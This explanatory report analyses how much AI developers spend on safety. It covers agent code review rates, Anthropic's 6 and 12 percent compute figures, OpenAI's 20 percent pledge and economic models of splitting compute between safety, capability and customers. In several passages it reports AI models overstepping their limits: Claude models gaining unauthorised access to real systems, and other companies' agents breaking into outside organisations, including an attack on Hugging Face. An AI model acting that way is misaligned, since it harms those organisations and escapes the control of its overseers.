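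Automated review creates some work for people too. In a survey described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89 percent of developers said they check whether AI comments on the pull requests they review are valid. The survey found no evidence that AI review eliminates the difficulty of handling more code. Interviews suggested that developers adopt AI review because the volume of code has grown.

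Automated review can still find bugs that other checks miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a retrospective analysis in which automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. All of those bugs had passed the checks in place at the time.

### Review rates in public code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular public repositories and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. Agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments on the rest. Maintainers may read a change without recording a review, so the true rate of human review is probably higher.

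AI developers' public repositories have higher review rates. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and counts a pull request as reviewed if somebody other than its author formally reviewed it. The rate stayed at about 80 percent for pull requests without signs of AI use. It was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs, but this gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors seem to account for it.

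The rate was below 30 percent for "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once. Their rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can account for at most about 20 points of their 50-point gap. Companies may also review their private code differently from the code they publish.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Human review also delays work. *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarises a study Anthropic published in October about its own workforce. By August, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80 percent of the time waiting for somebody to answer. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff more than half of their working week.

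An agent that spends 80 percent of its time waiting for people takes five hours to finish one hour of work. If people answered twice as fast, it would take three hours, while a model ten times as fast would still take 4.1. This is why The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* can describe human code review as the company's new bottleneck. The waiting probably uses little compute, since the chips can serve other sessions, so hardly any of this delay would appear in a compute report.

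Company accounts don't list wages for review time separately either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, as one of several measures of whether oversight keeps up with automated research. With such records, an analyst could replace the 15 minutes assumed here with a measured value.

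## How much goes to safety: company reports, staff numbers and pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development. The estimate covers one week, 13 to 20 July, and is part of the same set of measurements as the company's figures on oversight. Outsiders still have to judge what other developers spend on safety mostly from pledges, staff numbers and counts of published papers.

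Anthropic chose to measure compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). An auditor can check the number of chip-hours against scheduler records and cloud providers' bills. The share that goes to safety depends on what each job was for, which is harder to verify.

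### What Anthropic counted as safety work

The estimate's safety work includes alignment research (making systems act as people intend), interpretability and evaluation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Soni reports that when a job advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. The company therefore calls its figures conservative.

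How conservative Anthropic's safety figures are depends on how much work serves both safety and capability, which isn't in the news coverage. Suppose research used 100,000 chip-hours in a week, with 6,000 for safety alone, 10,000 for work that served both aims equally and 84,000 for capability alone. Anthropic's rule, which counts only the work done for safety alone, gives a safety share of 6 percent. Splitting the shared work evenly would give 11 percent, and counting all of it as safety would give 16 percent.

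The rule is clearly cautious only for projects split evenly between safety and capability. If Anthropic counts a project that is three-quarters safety and one-quarter capability entirely as safety, the 6 percent includes some capability work. Including evaluation also affects comparisons between companies. If evaluation made up 2 of the 6 percentage points, a company that did the same work but counted pre-release tests as product work would report 4 percent.

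Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a similar rule, but for limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research escape the limit. They also treat jobs that use little compute as negligible, which makes sense for a limit because such jobs use up little of it, but makes less sense for measuring safety effort because a good deal of safety research runs on few chips.

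One week is also a short sample, because a few large jobs can dominate research compute. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips on research, with 6,000 on safety and 40,000 on one large training run. When the run ends, the company reassigns those 40,000 chips to customer use. The safety share of research compute rises from 6 to 10 percent, although the safety teams still have 6,000 chips. Anthropic later delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A sample taken during such a delay could show a higher safety share for the same reason.

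The sample week also came before Anthropic's response to its own security failures. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 31 August 2026). The July figure doesn't include any resources it moved after that report. Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly, and a quarterly average would be much harder to distort, by accident or by choosing a favourable week.

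### Two readings of the 12 percent

Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, which news outlets explain in two incompatible ways. Soni, Infobae, Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* report that safety's share rose to 12 percent for research carried out by AI. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that 12 percent of all research compute went to research carried out by AI, whether for safety or capability.

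The explanation that Soni and the others give is very probably right. Anthropic called both figures conservative because it had counted work split evenly between safety and capability as capability. That reason applies to the 12 percent only if it is a safety share, since how shared work is labelled doesn't affect how much research AI carries out. EconoTimes also published its article more than five weeks after the others.

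If 12 percent is the safety share within AI-driven research, it also limits how large that research could have been. Let *a* be AI-driven research's share of all research compute:

safety share of the remaining research = (6% − 12% × a) ÷ (1 − a)

| AI-driven research as a share of research compute | Safety share of the remaining research |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 0% |

AI-driven research can't have used more than about half of research compute, because safety's share of the rest would then be negative. Claude "leads" 26 percent of research work, but that figure can't be used for *a*, because Anthropic measured it in August, using records of the work such as Slack messages rather than chip-hours.

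Chan and colleagues ask whether automating AI research will speed up capabilities more than safety. The gap between 6 and 12 percent is relevant because it shows that in July, AI-driven research at Anthropic used a larger share of its compute on safety than other research did. This may only be because the company's largest training runs, which are capability work and use a great many chips, fell outside the AI-driven category. The percentages also measure only resources, and safety research could receive a larger share and still progress more slowly than capabilities research.

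### How the figures became "6 to 12 percent for safety monitoring"

Some reports combined the two figures into a range. Ghaffary wrote in the Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. Scripps News reported the same range but said it depended on the task.

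This wording replaces research compute with all computing resources, including the chips that serve customers. It presents an overall average and the figure for one part of the research as the two ends of a range. It also describes safety research as monitoring, perhaps because Anthropic described its monitoring of agents in the same post.

The effect on the finding is large. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, or about $750 million in an average week. If about two-thirds of that went to research, as in the first half of the year, the figures work out as follows:

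| Description of the figure | Calculation | Implied weekly spending |
|---|---|---|
| 6 percent of research compute went to safety work | 750 × 0.66 × 0.06 | about $30 million |
| 6 to 12 percent of computing resources went to safety monitoring | 750 × 0.06 to 750 × 0.12 | $45 million to $90 million |

These amounts are rough, partly because the two-thirds includes staff use of Claude that isn't research. Even so, the mistaken version is one and a half to three times too high and assigns the money to the wrong activity.

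It also invites a false comparison with OpenAI, whose monitoring uses about 20 percent as much compute as the inference it covers. OpenAI's percentage has a much smaller base, and Anthropic's figures don't measure how much compute monitoring uses. Comparing the 20 percent with "6 to 12 percent" would therefore wrongly suggest that OpenAI devotes two or three times as large a share of its compute to monitoring as Anthropic does.

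### Why a change is not a level

OpenAI was shifting 5 to 10 percent of its compute towards safety, according to a remark attributed to its chief research officer, Mark Chen, in MIT Technology Review in September 2026. Without the starting share, readers can't work out the resulting share. A company that goes from 1 to 6 percent has made a large change but still devotes a smaller share of its compute to safety than one that has stayed at 15 percent.

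The phrase is also ambiguous. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, 60 of them for research.

| Possible meaning of "5 to 10 percent" | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|
| That share of all compute moves to safety | 3 units | 8 to 13 units |
| That share of research compute moves to safety | 3 units | 6 to 9 units |
| Safety's share of all compute rises from 5 to 10 percent | 5 units | 10 units |

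It also matters whether OpenAI counts its new monitoring as safety. If monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers, and that inference makes up a quarter to a half of total compute, monitoring takes 5 to 10 percent of the total. If OpenAI counts this as safety, the whole shift could consist of monitoring, with no additional safety research.

The shift may not have been permanent either. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which put it at a competitive disadvantage. During such a pause, a developer can use the chips meant for training those models for safety work, then return them to training afterwards.

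In February 2026, The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* reported that OpenAI had moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT, citing ten current and former employees. Chen disputed this, saying long-term research still accounted for "the majority of our compute and investment". Both claims could be true. If long-term research had fallen from 80 to 60 percent of compute, for example, it would have lost resources but kept the majority. Chen also didn't define "long-term, foundational research". He said its goal was an automated researcher, and work towards that could be mainly capability research.

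Staff reassignments raise the same problem. A statement attributed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 30 November 2026 said the company had reassigned about 100 technical staff. That is about 2 percent of the roughly 5,300 people Anthropic employed at the end of September, and a larger but unknown share of its technical staff. Even if all 100 moved to safety, an outsider would need to know how many people already worked on it, how many left in the same period and how long the newcomers will stay to judge the effect on safety staffing.

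One hundred employees cost little compared with compute. Anthropic's personnel costs in the third quarter averaged about $320,000 per employee, or about $32 million for 100 people. The company spent that much on compute about every seven hours. Cost is a poor measure of their value, since a hundred experienced engineers could double the size of a safety team. But a company could reassign many staff without any visible effect on a compute report.

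### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to aligning superintelligence.

The words "to date" limited the pledge to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity later grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2 percent of the new total. The pledge also left the time period unclear. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips, the pledge could mean 20,000 chips for the team throughout the four years, or the equivalent of 20,000 chips for one year spread over four, which is 5,000 at any one time. Many people remember the promise as a fifth of OpenAI's compute, which is more than either interpretation required once the company had grown.

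OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Leike's criticism by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. In August 2024 he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company, and presented this as what it had said in July 2023. But OpenAI could keep this promise without keeping the 2023 pledge, which was for research on superintelligence. The new promise covers all safety efforts, which could include filters on ChatGPT and tests before release. It also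 appears to apply to all of OpenAI's computing resources, a larger base than the 2023 pledge used.

OpenAI didn't publish records that would let outsiders check either version, so the evidence that it broke the 2023 pledge is testimony from people close to the team. Their accounts agree with Leike's public complaint, but some of these people had left in a dispute with the company. The pledge would have been much easier to check if OpenAI had stated how many chip-hours it owed the team each year.

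### What staff numbers leave out

Outsiders who have no figures on compute often count safety staff instead. They can use job titles, team pages and statements by former employees. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

Such a count depends heavily on who qualifies. A narrow definition leaves out people who test models for release, secure the company's computers or catch customers who break its rules. Reorganisations also affect the count. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* relays a New Yorker profile in which Altman says his "vibes" don't fit with much traditional AI safety work, and adds that OpenAI disbanded safety-focused teams. When a team is disbanded, its members may leave or continue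 the same work under another name, but a count based on team names falls in either case.

Departures can also add to safety work elsewhere. Former OpenAI safety researchers founded Anthropic, so the field lost less than OpenAI did when they left.

Safety staff can be short of compute, as the Superalignment team reportedly was. The Irish Times reports that OpenAI researchers apply to senior executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that those working on anything other than language models often got none, or too few to test their ideas. Two companies with 50 safety researchers each could therefore do very different amounts of research.

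A headcount also doesn't measure experience. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in 2026, says that in three and a half years he never, to his knowledge, met a colleague who had worked on aircraft or nuclear reactor safety. His account appears in the newsletter thezvi. Moving product engineers to a safety team would raise its headcount without adding that kind of expertise.

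Headcounts also become less informative as AI does more of the research. Ten safety researchers who each direct dozens of agents may do more than thirty with none. Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of research spending, which is the portion spent on machines rather than people.

### Published papers and outside scorecards

Another substitute is the share of research papers that are about safety, which analysts calculate by classifying papers by keywords or with software. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. This figure covers universities and companies worldwide, so it measures the field's attention to safety and not any developer's budget.

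Safety's share of a single company's published papers can be badly misleading, because companies keep much of their capability research secret. Suppose a developer completes 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others. Safety then makes up 40 percent of its papers but 10 percent of its projects. If the safety projects used fewer chips than average, their share of compute would be lower still. Secrecy can also make safety's share of papers too low, for example when a company doesn't publish research on biological weapons because the results are dangerous.

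Counting papers gives each one the same weight, however much it cost. An analyst also has to decide whether a paper that improves a model's accuracy counts as safety research. This is often unclear, as the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined show.

Scorecards cover a wider range of behaviour. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade developers. They use public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, and the grades cover six areas:

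- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

These grades mostly concern policies, tests and openness, so they are poor evidence on spending. A company can do well by publishing a detailed plan even if its teams are too small to carry it out, and it gets little credit for good work it keeps private. The grades also depend on the choice and weighting of areas and on the panel's judgement. A company that cut safety research but published more about its risks might keep the same overall grade.

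A scorecard can show things that a spending figure doesn't, such as whether a company has a written rule for delaying a release. It is better used alongside a figure for the share of resources that goes to safety than as an estimate of that share.

### The proposal to spend a third on safety

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They reasoned that developers were putting vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into safety, while several technical safety problems had no known solution. These problems included overseeing systems more capable than the people checking them, understanding how models work internally and testing for dangerous abilities.

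A common minimum could also help companies that spend more on safety compete, since one that gives a third of its research budget to safety may fall behind rivals that don't. InfoCom reports that OpenAI makes a similar case for shared safety standards, which it says would let companies continue their work without putting the more cautious ones at a disadvantage.

Few developers would meet the target without a large change. Six percent of research compute is less than a fifth of the one-third target, although the proposal concerns budgets, which also include salaries. Suppose a research budget of 100 consists of 85 for compute and 15 for staff, about the ratio of Anthropic's total compute and personnel costs in the third quarter. If safety gets 6 percent of the compute (5.1) and 30 percent of the staff (4.5), its share of the budget is 9.6 percent. Even if every researcher moved to safety,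 the share would reach only 20 percent, so a developer with such a budget can meet the target only by moving a large part of its compute to safety.

Adding compute to meet a target may not be the most useful way to help safety research. Infobae and Business Today report Anthropic's caveat that some safety research needs less compute and relies more on human expertise. A team that needs ten more specialists but gets 10,000 more chips may run larger experiments than its questions require, in which case the company would meet the target but learn little from the extra spending.

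Robinson made a more basic objection on The Ezra Klein Show, saying that alignment is a science problem and that the field lacks knowledge of how to solve it, not resources or effort. If he is right, tripling a safety budget won't triple progress. But new science also needs people, equipment and time for failed attempts, so his view is a better argument against expecting quick results than against spending more. It would count against a sudden increase in spending if there were too few good ideas or qualified people to use the money.

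A spending target also gives companies a reason to relabel other work as safety. In the earlier feedback-training example, a company could triple its reported safety spending, from 20 to 60, without changing anything it did. The rule that Anthropic used for evenly shared work would limit this if auditors could check the labels. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) estimates that strong auditing could keep the error in compute reports to about 6 percent when companies have reasons to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than Anthropic's whole safety share, which was around 4 percent, but it would matter much less against a target of a third.

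A company that reports honestly can still meet a percentage target for safety by shrinking its total research compute. For example, a company with 100 units of research compute, 10 of them for safety, could cut capability research from 90 units to 20 and use the freed chips to serve more customers. Safety's share would rise from 10 to 33 percent, but the amount of safety research would stay the same. People who mainly want slower progress in capabilities would welcome this, but people who want more safety research would gain nothing. A target could prevent this by also setting a minimum number of chip-hours and staff.

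IFP, a US think tank, proposes making the reallocation conditional instead of fixing a permanent share. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers and developing applications, or to research that makes further automation safer or society more resilient.

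This approach avoids imposing the same share on a company whose models pose little danger, but it depends on detecting danger in time. Safety research that begins at the threshold may be too late to help with the model that crossed it. A company could also satisfy the proposal by moving everything to customers, without increasing safety research. A permanent minimum is better suited to slow research that has to start years before anyone needs the results.

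## Economic models of the choice between safety and capability spending

Whether a third of research spending is too much or too little for safety depends on what the next unit of money or compute would achieve in each use, which economists call its marginal value. If the harm one more chip-hour would prevent in safety research is worth more than what it would earn in capability research, the company should move it to safety. As long as each extra unit adds less than the one before, a fixed budget does the most good when marginal values are equal in every use.

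Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and gives *c* units to capability research and *s* to safety research. Capability research produces benefits of 20√c and safety research prevents harm worth 10√s, both in millions of dollars. One more unit then adds about 10 ÷ √c in capability research or 5 ÷ √s in safety research. These are equal when capability research gets four times as much as safety:

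10 ÷ √80 = 5 ÷ √20 = 1.12

The best safety share is therefore 20 percent if the decision-maker counts every benefit and every harm. A company has reason to count differently, because part of what it earns from a better model is business taken from rivals, which makes society no richer, and because outsiders may suffer most of the harm if something goes wrong. The table assumes that business taken from rivals raises the company's return on capability research by half, and that the company bears a third of any harm.

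| Who chooses | Value of capability research | Value of safety research | Best safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 20√c | 10√s | 20% |
| Company that takes business from rivals | 30√c | 10√s | 10% |
| Company that bears a third of the harm | 20√c | 3.3√s | 2.7% |
| Company in both positions | 30√c | 3.3√s | 1.2% |

These falls are steep because the model assumes that benefits rise with the square root of spending. If benefits rose with the logarithm of spending instead, and society's best share were still 20 percent, a company that bore a third of the harm would choose 7.7 percent rather than 2.7 percent. Without estimates of how benefits rise with spending, outsiders can't tell from a reported share, such as Anthropic's 6 percent of research compute, whether the company spends too little on safety.

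### Competition and shared harm in a race

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each choose how much compute to put into capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain. When the companies race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If they all used the same capability research share, chosen to maximise their combined gains, that period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to about 4 percent.

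Such a rule would nearly halt capability research. Under Gan's formula for arrival dates, arrival would take 69 months only if developers used about 0.06 percent of their compute for capability research, compared with 50 percent in the race.

Gan removes the two incentives one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the gap in catastrophe probability. Removing the contest for the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap. When Gan removes the shared harm first, the contest accounts for a smaller share. The contest's average share over the two orders, which is its Shapley value, is 65 percent. This average falls to 44 percent if racing carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe instead of 75 percent.

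The contest plays a large role partly because of how Gan built the model. Gan assumed that racing companies put half their compute into capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. Impatience and shared harm explain only a small part of that choice in the model, and the contest accounts for the rest. Real companies might race for another reason, such as a belief that the danger is far below 75 percent, but fitting the model this way would still attribute their behaviour to the contest.

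### Three uses for the same chips

Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a single company and a regulator instead of a race, and adds customers. The company starts by putting 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every field.

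Compute doubles every six months. The speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute used for capability research, and increases further as more capable models help with the work. At the starting shares, the period lasts 18 months. Halving the research share adds only 4.1 months, because a slower company reaches the later stages with more chips.

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, since the company also learns from studying models in use. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. The danger at any moment is:

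hazard = (danger of having such a model + danger of improving it × speed of progress) × e^(−knowledge)

If H is the hazard added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75 percent corresponds to an H of 1.39.

The regulator tries to make H as small as possible within two limits. The first is on lost services. In the main case, customers can lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. The second is that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. This deadline represents a rival that could overtake the company if it took longer.

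When the regulator can adjust all three shares, the condition of equal marginal values now requires the last unit of compute to be worth the same in capability research, safety research and service to customers.

### Who should give up compute for safety

Extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers immediately reduces the services they receive but doesn't slow capability progress. Taking it from research does slow progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability. The company also spends longer at each dangerous level, but in the main case the extra knowledge outweighs this, and a unit of compute taken from research removes 25 percent more hazard than a unit taken from customers.

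Slowing research also makes customers wait longer, both for better models and for the end of the takeoff period, when capability research no longer needs its chips. The second delay matters only if customers could use those chips. Gan compares two extreme cases, starting from a plan that gives 14.8 percent of compute to safety and 35.2 percent to customers.

| After the takeoff period | Customers' share of compute | Immediate rise in services | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if customers pay | Hazard removed per unit of lost service, if research pays |
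|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers can use all the freed chips | 95% | 64% | 0.084 | 0.062 |
| Customers can use none beyond their original share | 45% | 13% | 0.084 | 0.111 |

In the first case, the compute should come from customers, because finishing late would deprive them of a large increase in services. In the second, some should also come from capability research, because finishing brings customers little extra compute. The answer changes when customers' share after the takeoff period is 63.5 percent.

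A larger budget for lost services shifts the balance towards taking chips from research. Each further chip taken from customers is a greater loss to them than the last, because they have fewer left. Once the budget exceeds about 30 percent, taking chips from research causes a smaller loss than taking them from customers, even if customers could use every freed chip.

Research is also the better source in both cases if it starts with more than 64 percent of compute, because each percentage point taken from it then causes less delay. Gan points out that at least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, and concludes that Anthropic should fund extra safety work by slowing capability research. The evidence for this is weak. Excluding free users lowers the minimum to 66 percent, and subtracting 6 percent of that for safety work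 leaves 62 percent, which still includes staff use of Claude for purposes other than research. Gan accepts that the true research share could be below 64 percent.

### The fall from 75 to 51 percent

The timing of safety spending makes a large difference in Gan's results. Raising safety's share to a constant 14.8 percent of compute, with the increase taken entirely from customer services, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. Spending more of that safety compute early lowers the probability to 51 percent for the same loss of services. The best plan of this kind starts with more than a third of compute in safety, which leaves less than 17 percent for customers, and returns safety's share to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one more percentage point.

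Gan repeats the calculation with a starting probability of 25 percent, which the plan lowers to 14 percent. Gan scaled the danger down and kept everything else the same, so the plan again cuts total hazard by just under half. The second result is therefore not independent support for the first.

These figures follow from assumptions about the future. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 set of proposals for US regulation. The starting shares and the square roots are Gan's own assumptions.

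Gan bases the productivity of safety research on a single judgement. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, and calculates the rate of learning in safety research that would give the pause that effect. Gan acknowledges that this choice makes safety research productive.

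The next table changes one assumption at a time. In each row, safety gets a constant 14.5 percent of compute and customers bear the cost.

| Assumption | Probability of catastrophe with 5% for safety | With 14.5% for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| Safety research 1.5 times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% |
| Half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% |
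| Danger continues at full strength after the takeoff period | 99.98% | 99.3% |

If safety research is a quarter as productive as Gan assumes, nearly tripling its share of compute reduces the probability by about one percentage point. The model is therefore more useful for identifying which facts matter than for predicting the effect of a given safety share.

### Models that put safety later, or leave out customers

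Economists had modelled similar choices before Gan, and some reached the opposite conclusion about timing. Gan discusses Charles Jones's 2016 model, which divides research between ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, which divides scientists between consumption and safety technology. In both, society shifts resources towards safety as it grows richer, provided that the value of extra consumption falls quickly as consumption rises. For example, if doubling people's consumption cuts the value of one more unit to a quarter, they will give up at least four times as many units for the same improvement in their chance of survival.

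In Gan's model, compute for safety should fall over time relative to compute for customers. Losing a unit of service counts the same no matter when it happens or how well customers are already served, but safety knowledge gained late is of little use because the danger ends with the takeoff period. Adding chips also benefits customers but does not speed up safety learning, which depends on the percentage of compute it gets rather than the amount.

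The disagreement is therefore mostly about assumptions. A regulator has less reason to concentrate safety spending at the start if it thinks that the danger will continue for decades, or that rich customers will hardly mind slightly less service.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which companies, or a central planner, choose once how to divide resources between speed and safety. Dividing the industry among more companies shifts resources towards speed. This result assumes that total resources are fixed, so a new company adds competition without adding chips. The model has no customers whose compute could be moved to safety, so more safety always means less speed.

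### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The AI Futures Project wants the government to control when AI systems above a given level of capability arrive, mainly to reduce existential risk. As Gan describes it, the proposal would require companies to devote minimum shares of compute to customers and to transparent safety research. It would also limit the models that companies use for research and set a monthly ceiling on risk.

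If customers had to get at least 45 percent of compute and safety research at least 15 percent, capability research could use no more than 40 percent. In Gan's model, cutting that share from 50 to 40 percent would delay the end of the takeoff period by only about 1.3 months. The extra safety research would matter more. A plan with nearly the same shares lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 55 percent if customers can use at most 45 percent of compute.

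A minimum for safety spending alone would leave the companies racing. In Gan's model of three competitors, requiring each to spend 25 percent on safety reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 54 percent, while the common research share reduces it to about 4 percent. However, the reduction to 4 percent comes from nearly halting capability research, which is far more drastic than the minimums in the example.

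One objection is that customers might not be able to use their share. Idle compute would benefit nobody, although setting it aside would still slow capability research. This is probably not a problem for Anthropic while its compute is scarce, but it could become one if companies build capacity faster than demand grows.

Apart from the risk of relabelling, genuine safety research can make models more capable, and Gan tested how much that matters. If each unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does, the probability of catastrophe under a constant 14.5 percent safety share rises from 58.1 to 58.7 percent, so this overlap hardly weakens the rule in the model.

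A more serious objection is that the US may lose its lead if US companies must hold back and Chinese companies don't. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from US models and methods. Slower US progress would give them less to copy. The article concludes that limits on compute would reduce the US lead but probably not eliminate it. The 4.1-month delay from halving research in Gan's model is shorter than the six-to-seven-month lead, but not by much.

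Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the think tank IFP are more concerned about lost benefits. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, they warn that slower progress could delay cures for diseases and cheap robotic labour. In a follow-up, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they and their colleagues write that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, particularly if governments implement it badly. They want any rule to do little damage if the feared risks never appear, and to target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm. A permanent minimum share does not meet these criteria well because, unlike IFP's own threshold-based plan, it applies to harmless research too.

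Companies would also find it hard to adopt minimum shares by agreement. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, US antitrust law could treat such an agreement as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and existing exemptions give only partial protection. A government rule would reduce this problem.

### When safety spending helps capability, and when it competes

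The economic models above mostly treat safety and capability as competing for the same chips. Many people in the industry argue that the two also support each other. A company can't sell an AI model that is too unreliable or dangerous to release, so some safety work raises the return on money already spent on capability.

In the following example, a company has 100 units to divide between capability research and safety work. Each unit of capability research adds $10 million to the value of its next model, and safety work raises the chance that the model is fit for release.

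| Capability units | Safety units | Value if released | Chance of release | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | $900 million | 60% | $540 million |
| 80 | 20 | $800 million | 75% | $600 million |
| 70 | 30 | $700 million | 80% | $560 million |

Increasing safety from 10 to 20 units pays for itself, but the next 10 units cost the company $40 million. A company interested only in profit would therefore stop at 20, even if those 10 extra units would prevent more than $40 million of harm to other people.

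There is good evidence that too little safety can waste capability spending. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents from 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems. OpenAI had to pause some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' safety concerns, so for the time being it couldn't sell a model it had paid to develop.

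Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that the benefits go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei says that many of Anthropic's hires came because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice, and that he sometimes sees a similar effect among customers.

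The person making this claim has an interest in the conclusion. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi accepts that the effect is real and usually good. But he suspects that some candidates praise Anthropic's practices because they want to fit in there, which would give its competitors a false impression of what attracts recruits. He also thinks Anthropic's standard is far too low, so persuading others to match it wouldn't achieve enough.

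The evidence on customer trust is weaker. Anthropic still raised a record sum on the stock market less than four months after disclosing its models' break-ins. Its reputation for caution may have helped it recover, or customers may care more about what the models can do.

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that safety and capability compete, because every week a company holds back gives its rivals time to release a better model and attract its customers, investors and researchers. It reports that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released the model anyway. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. This exception suggests that OpenAI's safeguards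 don't always earn back what they cost.

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that safer development need not be slower, because some policies reduce risk with little effect on innovation. Their main example is building up the government's ability to regulate in case regulation becomes necessary. Such policies require few chips, so a company must still choose between using its chips to train its next model and using them to test its current one.

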